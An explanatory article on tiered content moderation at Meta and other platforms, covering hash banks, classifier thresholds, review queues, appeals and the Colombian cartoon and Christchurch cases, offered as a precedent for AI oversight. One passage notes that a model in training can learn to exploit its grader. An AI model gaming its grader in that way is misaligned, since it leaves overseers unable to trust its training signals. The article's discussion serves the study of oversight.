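# Tiered escalation in social media content moderation as a precedent for AI oversight

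## How platform moderation is organised, and why it is compared with AI oversight

Content moderation means blocking, removing or reducing the visibility of posts that break an online platform's rules. On the largest platforms, software and people share this work in tiers, which are levels of review with their own reviewers, costs and powers. The tiers form a cascade, in which cheaper tiers handle most posts and pass some to more expensive ones. Moderators call this step escalation. Triggers can include uncertainty about a post, the severity of the suspected harm, the prominence of the person posting, or a complaint. Developers of AI systems now review their models' output and training data in a broadly similar way, so people who work on AI oversight are interested in how moderation has gone.

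*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, sets out the usual sequence of moderation steps. It draws on two years of talks with six companies, including Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Google (which owns YouTube). The sequence is simplified and may not match any one service exactly. For example, Reddit relies heavily on volunteer moderators, and at Lego Life, a children's app, people check every post before anyone else can see it. Meta has published the most about its own arrangements, so the invented post that follows is on Facebook.

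### One post, tier by tier

A shopkeeper arrives at work and finds an ethnic slur painted on her shutter. She posts a photo of it with a caption that repeats the slur and adds "home sweet home". She means the caption bitterly, but a stranger could take it for an insult.

In **hash matching**, software reduces the photograph to a compact fingerprint, called a hash, before the post appears and compares it with the fingerprints of files that reviewers have already found to break the rules. A match blocks publication. No person takes part, and a post that passes typically goes live within seconds. The shopkeeper took her picture that morning, so it has no match.

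**Classifier.** A classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule, then checks the post, usually also within seconds of upload. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that uses it to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The outcome depends on thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. The shopkeeper's post scores high because of the slur, but not high enough for automatic deletion. It joins a review queue and stays visible in the meantime, perhaps with less prominence.

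Most removals end at the automated stage. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish moderation data. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary, unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of that year.

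A post can also enter the queue when a user reports it. Reports matter more at Meta than they did a few years ago. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A passer-by who dislikes the caption reports the shopkeeper.

A frontline reviewer is a person, usually working for a contractor, who decides individual items against written rules. Meta sorts its queues by language and subject, and software ranks the items by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate the rules. The ranking involves trade-offs, because reviewing one post first leaves another up longer. Ofcom gives the example of a post that is probably very hateful with 100 views an hour, and one that may be mildly harmful with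 10,000 views an hour and rising.

The wait commonly lasts hours. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 9.2 hours to act on EU users' notices of illegal content on Facebook, and people reviewed every notice. TikTok's median for hate-speech reports was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025, and Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. These figures cover user reports. A post flagged only by a classifier can wait minutes or hours, and more urgent content may move ahead of it.

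Silver (2018), writing in *Hard Questions* as Facebook's head of operations, said that decisions about nudity can take seconds, while those about impersonation can take much longer. The shopkeeper's post also takes longer. Meta sometimes shows reviewers the comments under a post, which might have settled the matter, but nobody has commented yet. The reviewer could remove the post or leave it up, but he is unsure what the caption means, so he escalates the post.

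**Specialist team.** Such cases go to subject experts on Meta's Global Operations and Content Policy teams, according to the company's *How review teams work*. These experts know the rules in more depth than frontline reviewers do, and the policy staff write the rules. On timing, Meta's DSA report notes only that complex decisions may need guidance from specialised staff and therefore take longer. The hardest cases can go to senior leaders. Under a system called cross-check, posts from certain prominent accounts get extra review before Meta acts on them. The shopkeeper's account is not one of these. A specialist sees a slur, a joke and no sign of disapproval, and removes the post.

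**Appeal.** The shopkeeper can now ask for another review, as the passer-by could have if the decision had gone the other way. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta's median time for deciding appeals was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025, compared with 9.2 hours for acting on notices of illegal content, even though appeals come later in the cascade. EU users lodged about 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary Facebook content in those six months, or very roughly one for every ten removals (some appeals concerned earlier decisions). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* announces that Meta gave the EU binding promises in November 2026 to simplify reporting and appeals, which should make this tier easier to reach. In the shopkeeper's case, the second reviewer agrees with the first decision.

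**Outside board.** The last step is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to give independent rulings on important pieces of content. Meta put a trust between itself and the Board to keep the two separate. The shopkeeper can ask for a ruling but has no right to one. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members sets the criteria for choosing cases, such as their importance and their value as precedents. Her post might qualify if the Board wanted to settle how Meta should treat people who repeat a slur to condemn it. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets a target of 90 days for a standard decision. In urgent cases that Meta refers, the Board can publish a ruling as soon as 48 hours after accepting the case and allows itself up to 30 days.

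### Why platforms arrived at this design

The most obvious reason for tiered moderation is volume. People posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of it, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Even the suspicious fraction is too much for people to review. By late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, a figure Ofcom takes from the Oversight Board. Meta says it has a little over 15,000 reviewers. If that many people had split the 100 million equally, each would have had about four seconds per item over an eight-hour shift with no breaks.

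Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait, but the queue has no natural end. Ofcom points out that once reviewers had dealt with every user report and high-confidence flag, they could move on to a larger pool of posts with lower scores, and then to an even larger one. Each additional reviewer would tend to find less to act on. Checking everything before publication, as Lego Life does, would avoid some of these problems, but Ofcom thinks it may be too expensive for most services.

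Software helps platforms handle the volume of content, but they keep human moderators because many rules depend on context. According to Meta's DSA figures, automation accounted for 99% of spam removals on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, but only 15% of removals for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement. A spam link is much the same wherever it appears, but a remark that would be abusive between strangers may be harmless between old friends.

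The best outside evidence on this point comes from a study of Twitter shortly before its sale in late 2022. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from a single day and had trained native speakers label a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful. The classifiers they tested could not cleanly separate hateful tweets from those that were merely offensive or that quoted hate without endorsing it. But they were good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% by score, so reviewers who started at the top would find far more hate than reviewers who read at random. This is a strong argument for having software screen tweets before people review them, at least for hate speech in text, but a weaker one for letting software decide alone.

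In Facebook's early years, before it had a cascade, users reported posts and the company's teams read them one by one, as King and Gotimer recall in *How We Review Content*. Reviewing then became a large, partly outsourced operation. Silver counted 7,500 reviewers in July 2018, including employees, contractors and partner firms, and about 15,000 by that December. Spam had long gone to automated systems first. In August 2020, while the pandemic kept much of the review workforce at home, Facebook announced that it would extend this approach to every type of violation, leaving people more time for appeals, difficult cases and checks on the automation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. Meta (2026) plans to hand more review to newer AI systems and rely less on outside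 vendors, while people keep the riskiest decisions.

### How to count the mistakes

Any tier can get a post wrong in two ways. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against a post that broke no rule. A miss, or false negative, is a rule-breaking post that the system left up. Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules, and that its system removes 120:

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
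|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 80 | 40 (wrongful removals) | 120 |
| Left up | 20 (misses) | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. With a lower threshold, the same system might catch 95 of the 100 rule-breaking posts but also remove 300 harmless ones, which would raise recall to 95% and lower precision to 24%.

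The table also shows why rare violations are hard to police. The system wrongly removed only 40 of the 9,900 harmless posts, or 0.4%, but these mistakes made up a third of its removals because harmless posts far outnumbered violations.

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking posts. If the 10,000 posts drew a million views, and 500 of those were of posts that broke the rules, prevalence was 0.05%. Views count even if the platform later removed the post. Because prevalence depends on views, a missed post that goes viral can outweigh all the other misses combined, and one that nobody sees has no effect. Meta and YouTube both treat a measure of this kind as their main metric.

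Recall is harder to estimate than precision. A platform can estimate precision by rechecking a sample of its own removals. To estimate recall, it must also look for violations among posts that nobody flagged. Because violations are rare, this takes a very large sample or a carefully chosen one. This is why Tonneau and colleagues needed so many labels, with three people judging each tweet.

### The same problem in AI

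Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more material to judge than their experts can read, including their models' output. A chatbot's reply appears as soon as the model generates it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) observes that AI companies therefore rely heavily on automated moderation, and no person applies the rules as the reply is generated.

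Developers shape a model with training signals, which are labels, scores or preferences that change its behaviour during training. Producing these signals by careful reading is slow. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of a million answers, the job would take about 83 years of full-time work. Developers therefore have automated judges assess the answers first. The judge is often a language model, known as an LLM judge, which grades the answers against written instructions. People above it check samples of its work and take the cases that seem too doubtful or too dangerous to leave to it.

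Moderation already contains a small version of this arrangement. When a reviewer at Meta rules on a post, the decision also becomes training material for the classifiers, so a reviewer who misreads the shopkeeper's caption may train them to misread similar captions. In AI training, the whole purpose of the judgment is to train the model, and a bad judgment can change how the model behaves with everyone who uses it.

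Platforms have used tiered escalation for years, and some of the results are public, including the errors and delays. How much of that experience applies to reviewing a model's answers or training examples, and where would it mislead an AI developer?

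## Matching known content, and evasion of automated filters

Hash matching repeats decisions that people have already made, so it could do nothing about the shopkeeper's new photograph.

### From one decision to many

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling on a wrongly removed image, describes how the process works at Meta:

1. A frontline reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule and proposes it for a bank, which is a store of hashes of judged files. For some banks, a second reviewer must agree.
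2. Software computes the image's hash and adds it to the bank. Each bank corresponds to a rule or part of one, such as the ban on content from criminal organisations.
3. When someone uploads an image, the software computes its hash in the same way and compares it with the hashes in the bank.
4. If two hashes are close enough, the system does whatever staff have set that bank to do. It may delete the post or cover it with a warning screen. Some banks hold images that reviewers have cleared, and there a match means that the system leaves the post alone.

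Meta can also run a bank over posts already on the site, so a new entry can take down a picture from years ago.

The kind of hash determines how closely two files must match. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so false matches hardly ever happen, but the method misses a copy that an app has saved in another format.

A perceptual hash is based on how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example. The software turns a picture grey, divides it into a grid of 25 squares and works out the average brightness of each. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the overall average. The resulting string of 25 digits is the hash.

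Real systems use longer hashes and more elaborate arithmetic. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the free release of PDQ, the company's method for matching photographs, and a related method for video. A PDQ hash has 256 bits. The software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, and an upload matches if that count is within the platform's chosen limit for at least one hash in the bank. PDQ's developers suggest a limit of 30.

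The Australian Federal Police tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. They wanted to spare officers from repeatedly viewing the same material, which they thought was happening hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that 99.96% of the images still matched their originals after conversion to another file format, and that in about 95% of cases the hash did not change. PDQ was slower than a cryptographic hash, but on a laptop it still took less than a tenth of a second for most images.

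### Where to set the distance limit

A distance limit of zero accepts only identical hashes. Raising the limit catches more heavily altered copies, but it also lets in more pictures that merely look similar. For some kinds of alteration, Dalins and colleagues found that the ordinary hashes of an original and its altered copy were almost as far apart as those of unrelated pictures. Catching those copies would have required several extra hashes for each picture and a limit of nearly 60, both of which make false matches more likely.

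Treating a distance of 60 as a match is risky because different photographs of similar subjects can have similar hashes. Two unrelated PDQ hashes should differ at about 128 of their 256 positions. If the bits were independent coin flips, the standard deviation would be 8, so a distance of 60 would be more than eight standard deviations below the average and would practically never occur by chance. But passport photos, for instance, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their hashes have a lot in common even when none is a copy of another. Ofcom gives the example that two similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not.

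Even a low error rate adds up on a large platform. If one harmless image in a million matched a bank entry, a service that checked a billion harmless images a day would produce a thousand false matches daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank is for and what happens after a match. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, a study of Microsoft's widely used hash, leaves the choice of limit to the software's users.

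Ofcom has connected this choice to the amount of human review. Its *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. The accompanying *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises services to have people check a larger share of matches if they have set the system to catch as much as possible or if they rely on unverified hashes. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, a hash counts as verified only if someone had determined that the image was abusive by the time the hash entered the database. A service with good evidence that its matches are accurate may reasonably check fewer of them, because waiting for a reviewer leaves the victim's picture online for longer.

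### Databases that companies share

A company can share a hash without sharing the file. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse, which most organisations cannot legally possess. Ofcom's 2022 overview lists several databases of such material, including those of the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The StopNCII database covers intimate images that victims have submitted. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Meta helped to found, runs a database for terrorist material.

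A shared hash database lets a small platform use judgments that it lacks the resources to make itself. However, the platform often cannot check them, because a hash does not show what the picture was or why someone added it, and the platform cannot look at the original if it is illegal to hold. Ofcom notes that operators commonly allow many companies to search a database but only a few trusted organisations to edit it. This reduces the number of bad entries, but it also means that the companies acting on a bad entry may be unable to notice it.

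### One wrong entry in Colombia

An image's hash does not depend on its caption. Suppose the specialist who removed the shopkeeper's post had also added her photograph to a bank. If a local newspaper then posted the same picture with a report on the vandalism, the platform would remove that post too, however clear the caption was.

In September 2020, amid protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers with batons beat someone on the ground. Three people saw the post and nobody reported it. Sixteen months later, Meta deleted it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

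Meta had also removed other people's posts of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). Each reviewer who upheld an appeal had in effect found that the bank entry was wrong, but the entry stayed in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time of the removal in this case, but the company had still not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the matter. Meta reversed the remaining removals and their penalties only after that.

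The 98% is the share of appeals that succeeded. The bank's error rate for this image was effectively 100%, because the cartoon broke no rule and Meta eventually restored every copy. The figure of 215 covers only the users who appealed, and many affected users never do. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

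Meta had told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type, but the cartoon got in anyway. A second reviewer is good at catching slips, but less so when both reviewers are likely to misread an image in the same way, as may well happen with a mock police crest that shows a beating.

The Board asked Meta to reassess entries that users often appealed successfully, to set time limits for doing so and to publish error rates. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry for human review after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Some teams already had this feature, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Staff also move wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks, which protect later copies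 from removal. For some established banks, Meta flagged entries with many appeals within 48 hours. It refused to publish error rates for individual banks, saying that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. The circuit breaker sensibly addresses what went wrong in Colombia, but without those rates outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company's classifiers did not detect the video. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, explained that the classifiers needed thousands of examples to learn from and that such events were rare. A more sensitive system might also have flagged streams of violent video games and made real emergencies harder to find. The first report of the video came 12 minutes after the broadcast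 ended.

Few people saw the original. It had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, including fewer than 200 during the broadcast. The copies were a much larger problem. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, gave these figures for the first 24 hours:

| | Videos |
|---|---:|
| Removed in total | about 1.5 million |
| Blocked at upload | more than 1.2 million |
| Removed after posting | about 300,000 |

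Facebook therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could see them. This is an impressive result for software working on a video that had not existed the day before, and no review workforce could have done it by hand. But the company did not estimate how many copies it missed, or how many views the other 300,000 received before it removed them. The removals continued well beyond the first day. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, Facebook later put the total at 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, a category that may be broader than copies of the video.

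The 300,000 copies got through largely because they varied. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had altered the video deliberately to defeat Facebook's matching, while many others had changed it unintentionally as they passed it on. Facebook added the versions to its own systems, shared them through GIFCT's database and began matching soundtracks as well as pictures.

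Each of the 800 versions accounted for nearly 1,900 removals on average, though the true spread was probably very uneven. The average still gives an idea of how many removals a single correct entry can produce. The Colombian cartoon shows that a mistaken entry can also produce many removals.

Rosen acknowledged that some people shared the video to condemn the violence, but Facebook banned it regardless, even as part of a news report. That made the video well suited to hash matching, because the decision to remove a copy did not depend on why someone had posted it.

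### Coded language

Text gives people more room to adapt, since they can replace a banned word with an innocent one that their audience understands. For example, anti-vaccine groups on Facebook have called themselves "dinner parties". The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* discusses this and a more serious case from Poland, in which a user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text that used the curtain to suggest that transgender people should kill themselves. Meta's automated systems failed to detect this meaning, although the user's profile described them as transphobic, and the post stayed up until the Board took the case.

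A bank of known images would not have matched a new picture. A classifier would have had to connect the colours, the pun and the profile, none of which broke a rule on its own. Adding the code word to a list of banned terms is a poor solution, because most people who use it are writing about real dinner parties, and a ban would encourage users to choose another word.

It is harder to say how often coded posts escape detection. The Board cites the Wilson Center, an American research institute, which regards coded abuse as the greatest obstacle to detecting gender-based attacks online. The Board's own evidence consists of individual cases, which show that the problem exists but not how large it is, and measuring it would require readers who know the codes.

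### Groups that come back

Organised groups adapt more persistently than most users. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, concludes that disrupting such groups usually moves them elsewhere and rarely ends their activity. For example, activity by Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped suddenly on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. The campaign returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, shortly before an election there. The people behind it had also started several smaller campaigns that worked differently.

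Scammers also changed their methods after Meta improved its detection of fake celebrity videos. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, but the scammers moved on to impersonating doctors, military personnel and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. The 80% fall therefore does not measure the change in fraud as a whole.

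Terrorist groups have been just as persistent. Meta removed about 1,100 accounts and other assets belonging to one organisation in December 2024, and about 4,300 more during a two-week operation the following February. Further rounds brought the total for 2025 and early 2026 to about 8,900. Meta reports that members complained that its platforms were difficult to operate on and that some wanted to leave, so the pressure had some effect. However, this evidence comes from Meta itself, and its figures exclude any networks it has not found.

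### Why fixed filters decay

A filter embodies what its makers knew when they built it. The world then changes, and people who lose posts learn something about what the filter catches. Suppose that 1,000 posts a day break a rule, and that a classifier removes 900 of them along with 100 harmless posts. Then the people behind 400 of the rule-breaking posts switch to a form that it does not recognise. If it still catches nine in ten of the other 600, it now removes 540:

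| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule-breaking posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals | 900 | 540 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 84% |
| Recall | 90% | 54% |

Precision has slipped only a little. Total removals have dropped by more than a third, which a manager could mistake for a sign that users are behaving better. Only a review of what the filter let through would reveal the sharp fall in recall. Ofcom therefore advises services that use hash matching to review undetected content as well, drawing on user reports, complaints and samples.

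User reports are not enough for this purpose. Nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast while it was live, and people who give money to a fake animal charity may never find out that it was fake. Some threats do not produce a post to review. Meta disabled more than 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It believes someone was storing them for later scams. Investigators found them partly because many had computer-generated Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use.

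Once someone has found the new material, a platform can update its filters. Adding a hash to a bank is the quickest fix, but it covers only that file and close copies. Retraining a classifier covers more, if people can find and label enough examples. Large language models reduce the need for labelled examples because they can assess material unlike anything in their training examples. Meta says that its newer AI tools help investigators identify some kinds of terrorist content about ten times faster. One of its automated systems found more than 100 propaganda links in over 10,000 comments and shares, with a precision of 100%. Meta gives no recall figure, so it is unclear how many links the system missed. In Colombia, a language model picks out accounts that appear to represent terrorist organisations, and a person makes the final decision.

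Adaptation is also a concern in AI training, where a model can learn to exploit its grader without anyone intending it to. The platforms' automated tier keeps up only if people continue to find what it misses and add new examples. A company that cut back on investigators might see little change in its removal figures at first, because existing entries would still match old material.

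## Confidence thresholds for automatic removal and human review

A common way to act on a classifier's scores is to set two thresholds. The software deletes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers. The best thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on the cost of human review.

### Deriving the two thresholds

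Suppose that a post has probability *p* of breaking a rule. A miss costs *L*, a wrongful removal costs *W*, and a review that always reaches the right answer costs *r*. The platform can do three things with the post:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---:|
| Leave it up | *pL* |
| Remove it | (1 − *p*)*W* |
| Send it to a reviewer | *r* |

Review is cheaper than leaving the post up if *r* < *pL*, which means that *p* > *r*/*L*. It is cheaper than removal if *r* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that *p* < 1 − *r*/*W*. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

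*r*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*W*.

With *L* = 10 and *W* = 5, the thresholds look like this:

| Cost of a review | Leave up | Send to a reviewer | Remove |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 2 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| 4 | below 0.33 | never | above 0.33 |

Each review is a greater burden when reviewers are scarce, because time spent on one post is taken from another. If the shopkeeper's post had a probability of 0.70, a person would review it when *r* is 0.5, but the software would delete it when *r* is 2. A shortage of reviewers widens the automatic zones at both ends, so the platform makes more mistakes of both kinds, whereas moving a single threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

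The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is older than social media. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace it to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, the first of them on character recognition, in which declining carried a fixed penalty.

Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range where review is the best option. If they misjudged one post in ten, then at *r* = 0.5 review would have the lowest expected loss, counting those errors, only from about 0.11 to 0.73. This suggests that less reliable reviewers should see fewer posts.

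*L* and *W* also vary from rule to rule. Missing a credible threat is much worse than missing a mild insult, and raising *L* to 100 cuts the lower threshold at *r* = 0.5 from 0.05 to 0.005. No measurement can settle these numbers, because choosing them means weighing harm to the people who see a post against harm to the person whose post is removed.

### When a score is not a probability

The derivation assumes that scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the posts scoring 0.80, for example, break the rule. Many classifiers are overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that a quarter of the posts scoring 0.95 are harmless. At *r* = 0.5 the software deletes all the posts with that score, at an expected cost of 1.25 each, when reviewing them would have cost 0.5 each. Similarly, if 15% of the posts scoring 0.03 break the rule, leaving one up without review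 has an expected cost of 1.5.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. These are small models, far behind the best of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. A more lasting lesson is that a model can have a low average calibration error and still be a bad moderator. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, and also the highest miss rate.

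Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with little computation. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature and converts the result back to a probability. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items. On the other half, scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

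The models' verdicts did not change, because the scaling keeps the scores in the same order and moves none of them across 0.5. But the effect would be large on a platform with an upper threshold of 0.90, where a post that used to score 0.95 would now go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which a model ranks posts, so it cannot help a model that ranks harmless posts above harmful ones. Hu also found that when people took over the items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the remaining items fell for every model, but by much more for some than for others. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling helped more when specialised safety models judged a chatbot's responses. For users' prompts, it was usually better to estimate each model's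 bias from a nearly empty input and correct for that.

Calibration on a test set may not hold on a real platform. Half of Hu's items were harmful, whereas only about 0.29% of the tweets in the Twitter study were hateful. If a score of 0.90 is calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, the evidence in the post favours a violation by nine to one. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rule, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 8%. A platform that kept its upper threshold at 0.90 without recalibrating would delete many harmless posts.

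### Several detectors, one decision

Some platforms buy scores from outside services that detect specific features, such as weapons or rude gestures, and then combine the scores to suit their own policies. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a children's platform that removes an image if it shows a child with either a weapon or physical violence. Each detector needs its own threshold because a score of 0.42 may be strong evidence from one detector and weak evidence from another.

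The method searches for the set of thresholds that catches the most violating content while keeping precision above a chosen minimum. It first replaces each score with its rank among that detector's scores, so differences in scale don't matter. It then adjusts all the thresholds together in small steps, with a heavy penalty whenever precision drops below the minimum. The search takes a few seconds and doesn't change the detectors.

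Son and colleagues tried this on Korean hate speech, with nine detectors and two jobs. One was to remove harmful comments automatically, and the other was to clear harmless comments so that nobody had to read them. They compared the best result for each job with that of a model trained specially for it:

| Job | Precision floor | Recall, tuned thresholds | Recall, special model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
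| Remove harmful comments | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| Remove harmful comments | 97.5% | 74% | 79% |
| Clear harmless comments | 90% | 31% | 28% |
| Clear harmless comments | 97.5% | 14% | 2% |

The method performed well for one that costs almost nothing to run, though the special model was better at removal under the stricter floor. Clearing comments was much harder. A comment counts as harmless only if none of the nine detectors flags it, and Son and colleagues suspect that clearing was difficult because there were few such comments. The balance between removal and clearing could be quite different on a platform where most posts are harmless.

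They also tested the method on 23,596 items from Azar, a live social app, using ten detectors. At a precision of 98.5%, it caught 6.5% more than thresholds the app's experts had set by hand. The absolute recall is confidential, so it is unclear how much either approach missed. The method handles one policy at a time, so a company with different rules for different countries would have to repeat the search for each.

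### Which post a reviewer sees first

A post sent to the review queue may never reach a reviewer. Meta ranks the queue by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports. Meta stopped this because too many reports concerned minor or plainly harmless posts, and the resulting decisions often did little to improve its classifiers.

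Meta's description gives no formula, but a simple one would multiply the three factors. Suppose two posts are equally severe. The first has a 50% chance of breaking a rule and will get 40 more views, while the second has a 10% chance and will get 50,000 more. The expected number of harmful views is 20 for the first and 5,000 for the second, so the second would go to a reviewer before the first, even though the software is much less certain whether the first breaks a rule.

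If higher-ranked posts keep arriving, the little-seen post stays at the back. Its remaining audience shrinks while it waits, which lowers its rank further, until a review could prevent almost nothing. The cost rule leads to the same result. If a miss costs only 0.4 because hardly anyone will see the post, a review that costs 0.5 is never worthwhile. This approach is a sensible way to reduce prevalence, which counts views, but it works less well for a teenager singled out by a cruel post in front of 40 classmates.

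*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that Facebook built to test moderation settings before adopting them. The simulator replays historical records of posts, views and reviewers' shifts under different settings. In one trial, the ranking multiplied predicted views by a boost for posts about civic matters, health or COVID. With a bigger boost, reviewers covered more of those topics but less of the widely seen content overall. A fairly low boost achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage, while modestly reducing coverage of widely seen content.

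Another formula added a term that grew with the time a post had been waiting. This helps posts at the back of the queue, and in the simulation it reduced missed deadlines, but it also made posts that needed escalation wait longer.

An entire queue can also go unreviewed if the same reviewers serve two queues and the software always picks from the more important one. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a rule that reserved 40% of picks for a less valuable group of queues. Strict ranking did better when there were few reviewers, but the 40% rule did better when there were more, because the strict order had placed the less valuable group ahead of a more valuable one. Facebook disguised the scales on its charts, so the size of these effects is unknown.

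### A price that depends on the queue

The derivation treats *r* as a fixed price. In a real queue, however, each post that goes to review delays the posts behind it, and the delay can be severe when reviewers are already busy. In one QUEST simulation, Facebook considered giving its reviewers in Texas an extra queue:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer hours available | 1,660 | 1,660 |
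| Hours of work | 1,601 | 1,653 |
| Share of time in use | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average time to a decision | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

About 3% more work made the average wait seven times longer, because posts arrive in bursts and reviewers clear the backlog in their spare time, which fell from 59 hours to 7. Lowering the review threshold slightly could lengthen waits just as much if it adds even a few posts to the workload of a team that is nearly at its limit.

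Lykouris and Weng therefore argue against fixed thresholds. In their mathematical model, software decides whether a new post stays up for now, whether it joins the review queue, and which post the next free reviewer gets. The software can identify a post's type, such as texts that contain a certain word, but only a reviewer can discover how harmful that particular post is.

Their rule estimates the expected harm from a post over its lifetime if nobody reviews it, and multiplies this by a constant. The post joins the review queue only if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting, so the threshold rises as the queue grows.

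For example, suppose that two types of post stay visible for 10,000 periods, and that half of the posts of one type are harmful and 95% of the other. With the constant that Lykouris and Weng recommend, a post of the evenly split type joins the queue for human review if no more than 35 others of its type are waiting. A post of the mostly harmful type joins only if no more than three are, because the software will usually be right to remove it anyway.

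Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, meaning the extra harm compared with an idealised system that has the same review capacity. If software decides everything, or people review everything, regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime of posts. Under the queue-sensitive rule, regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts stay visible 100 times longer, the guaranteed limit on regret rises about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on this rate in every case.

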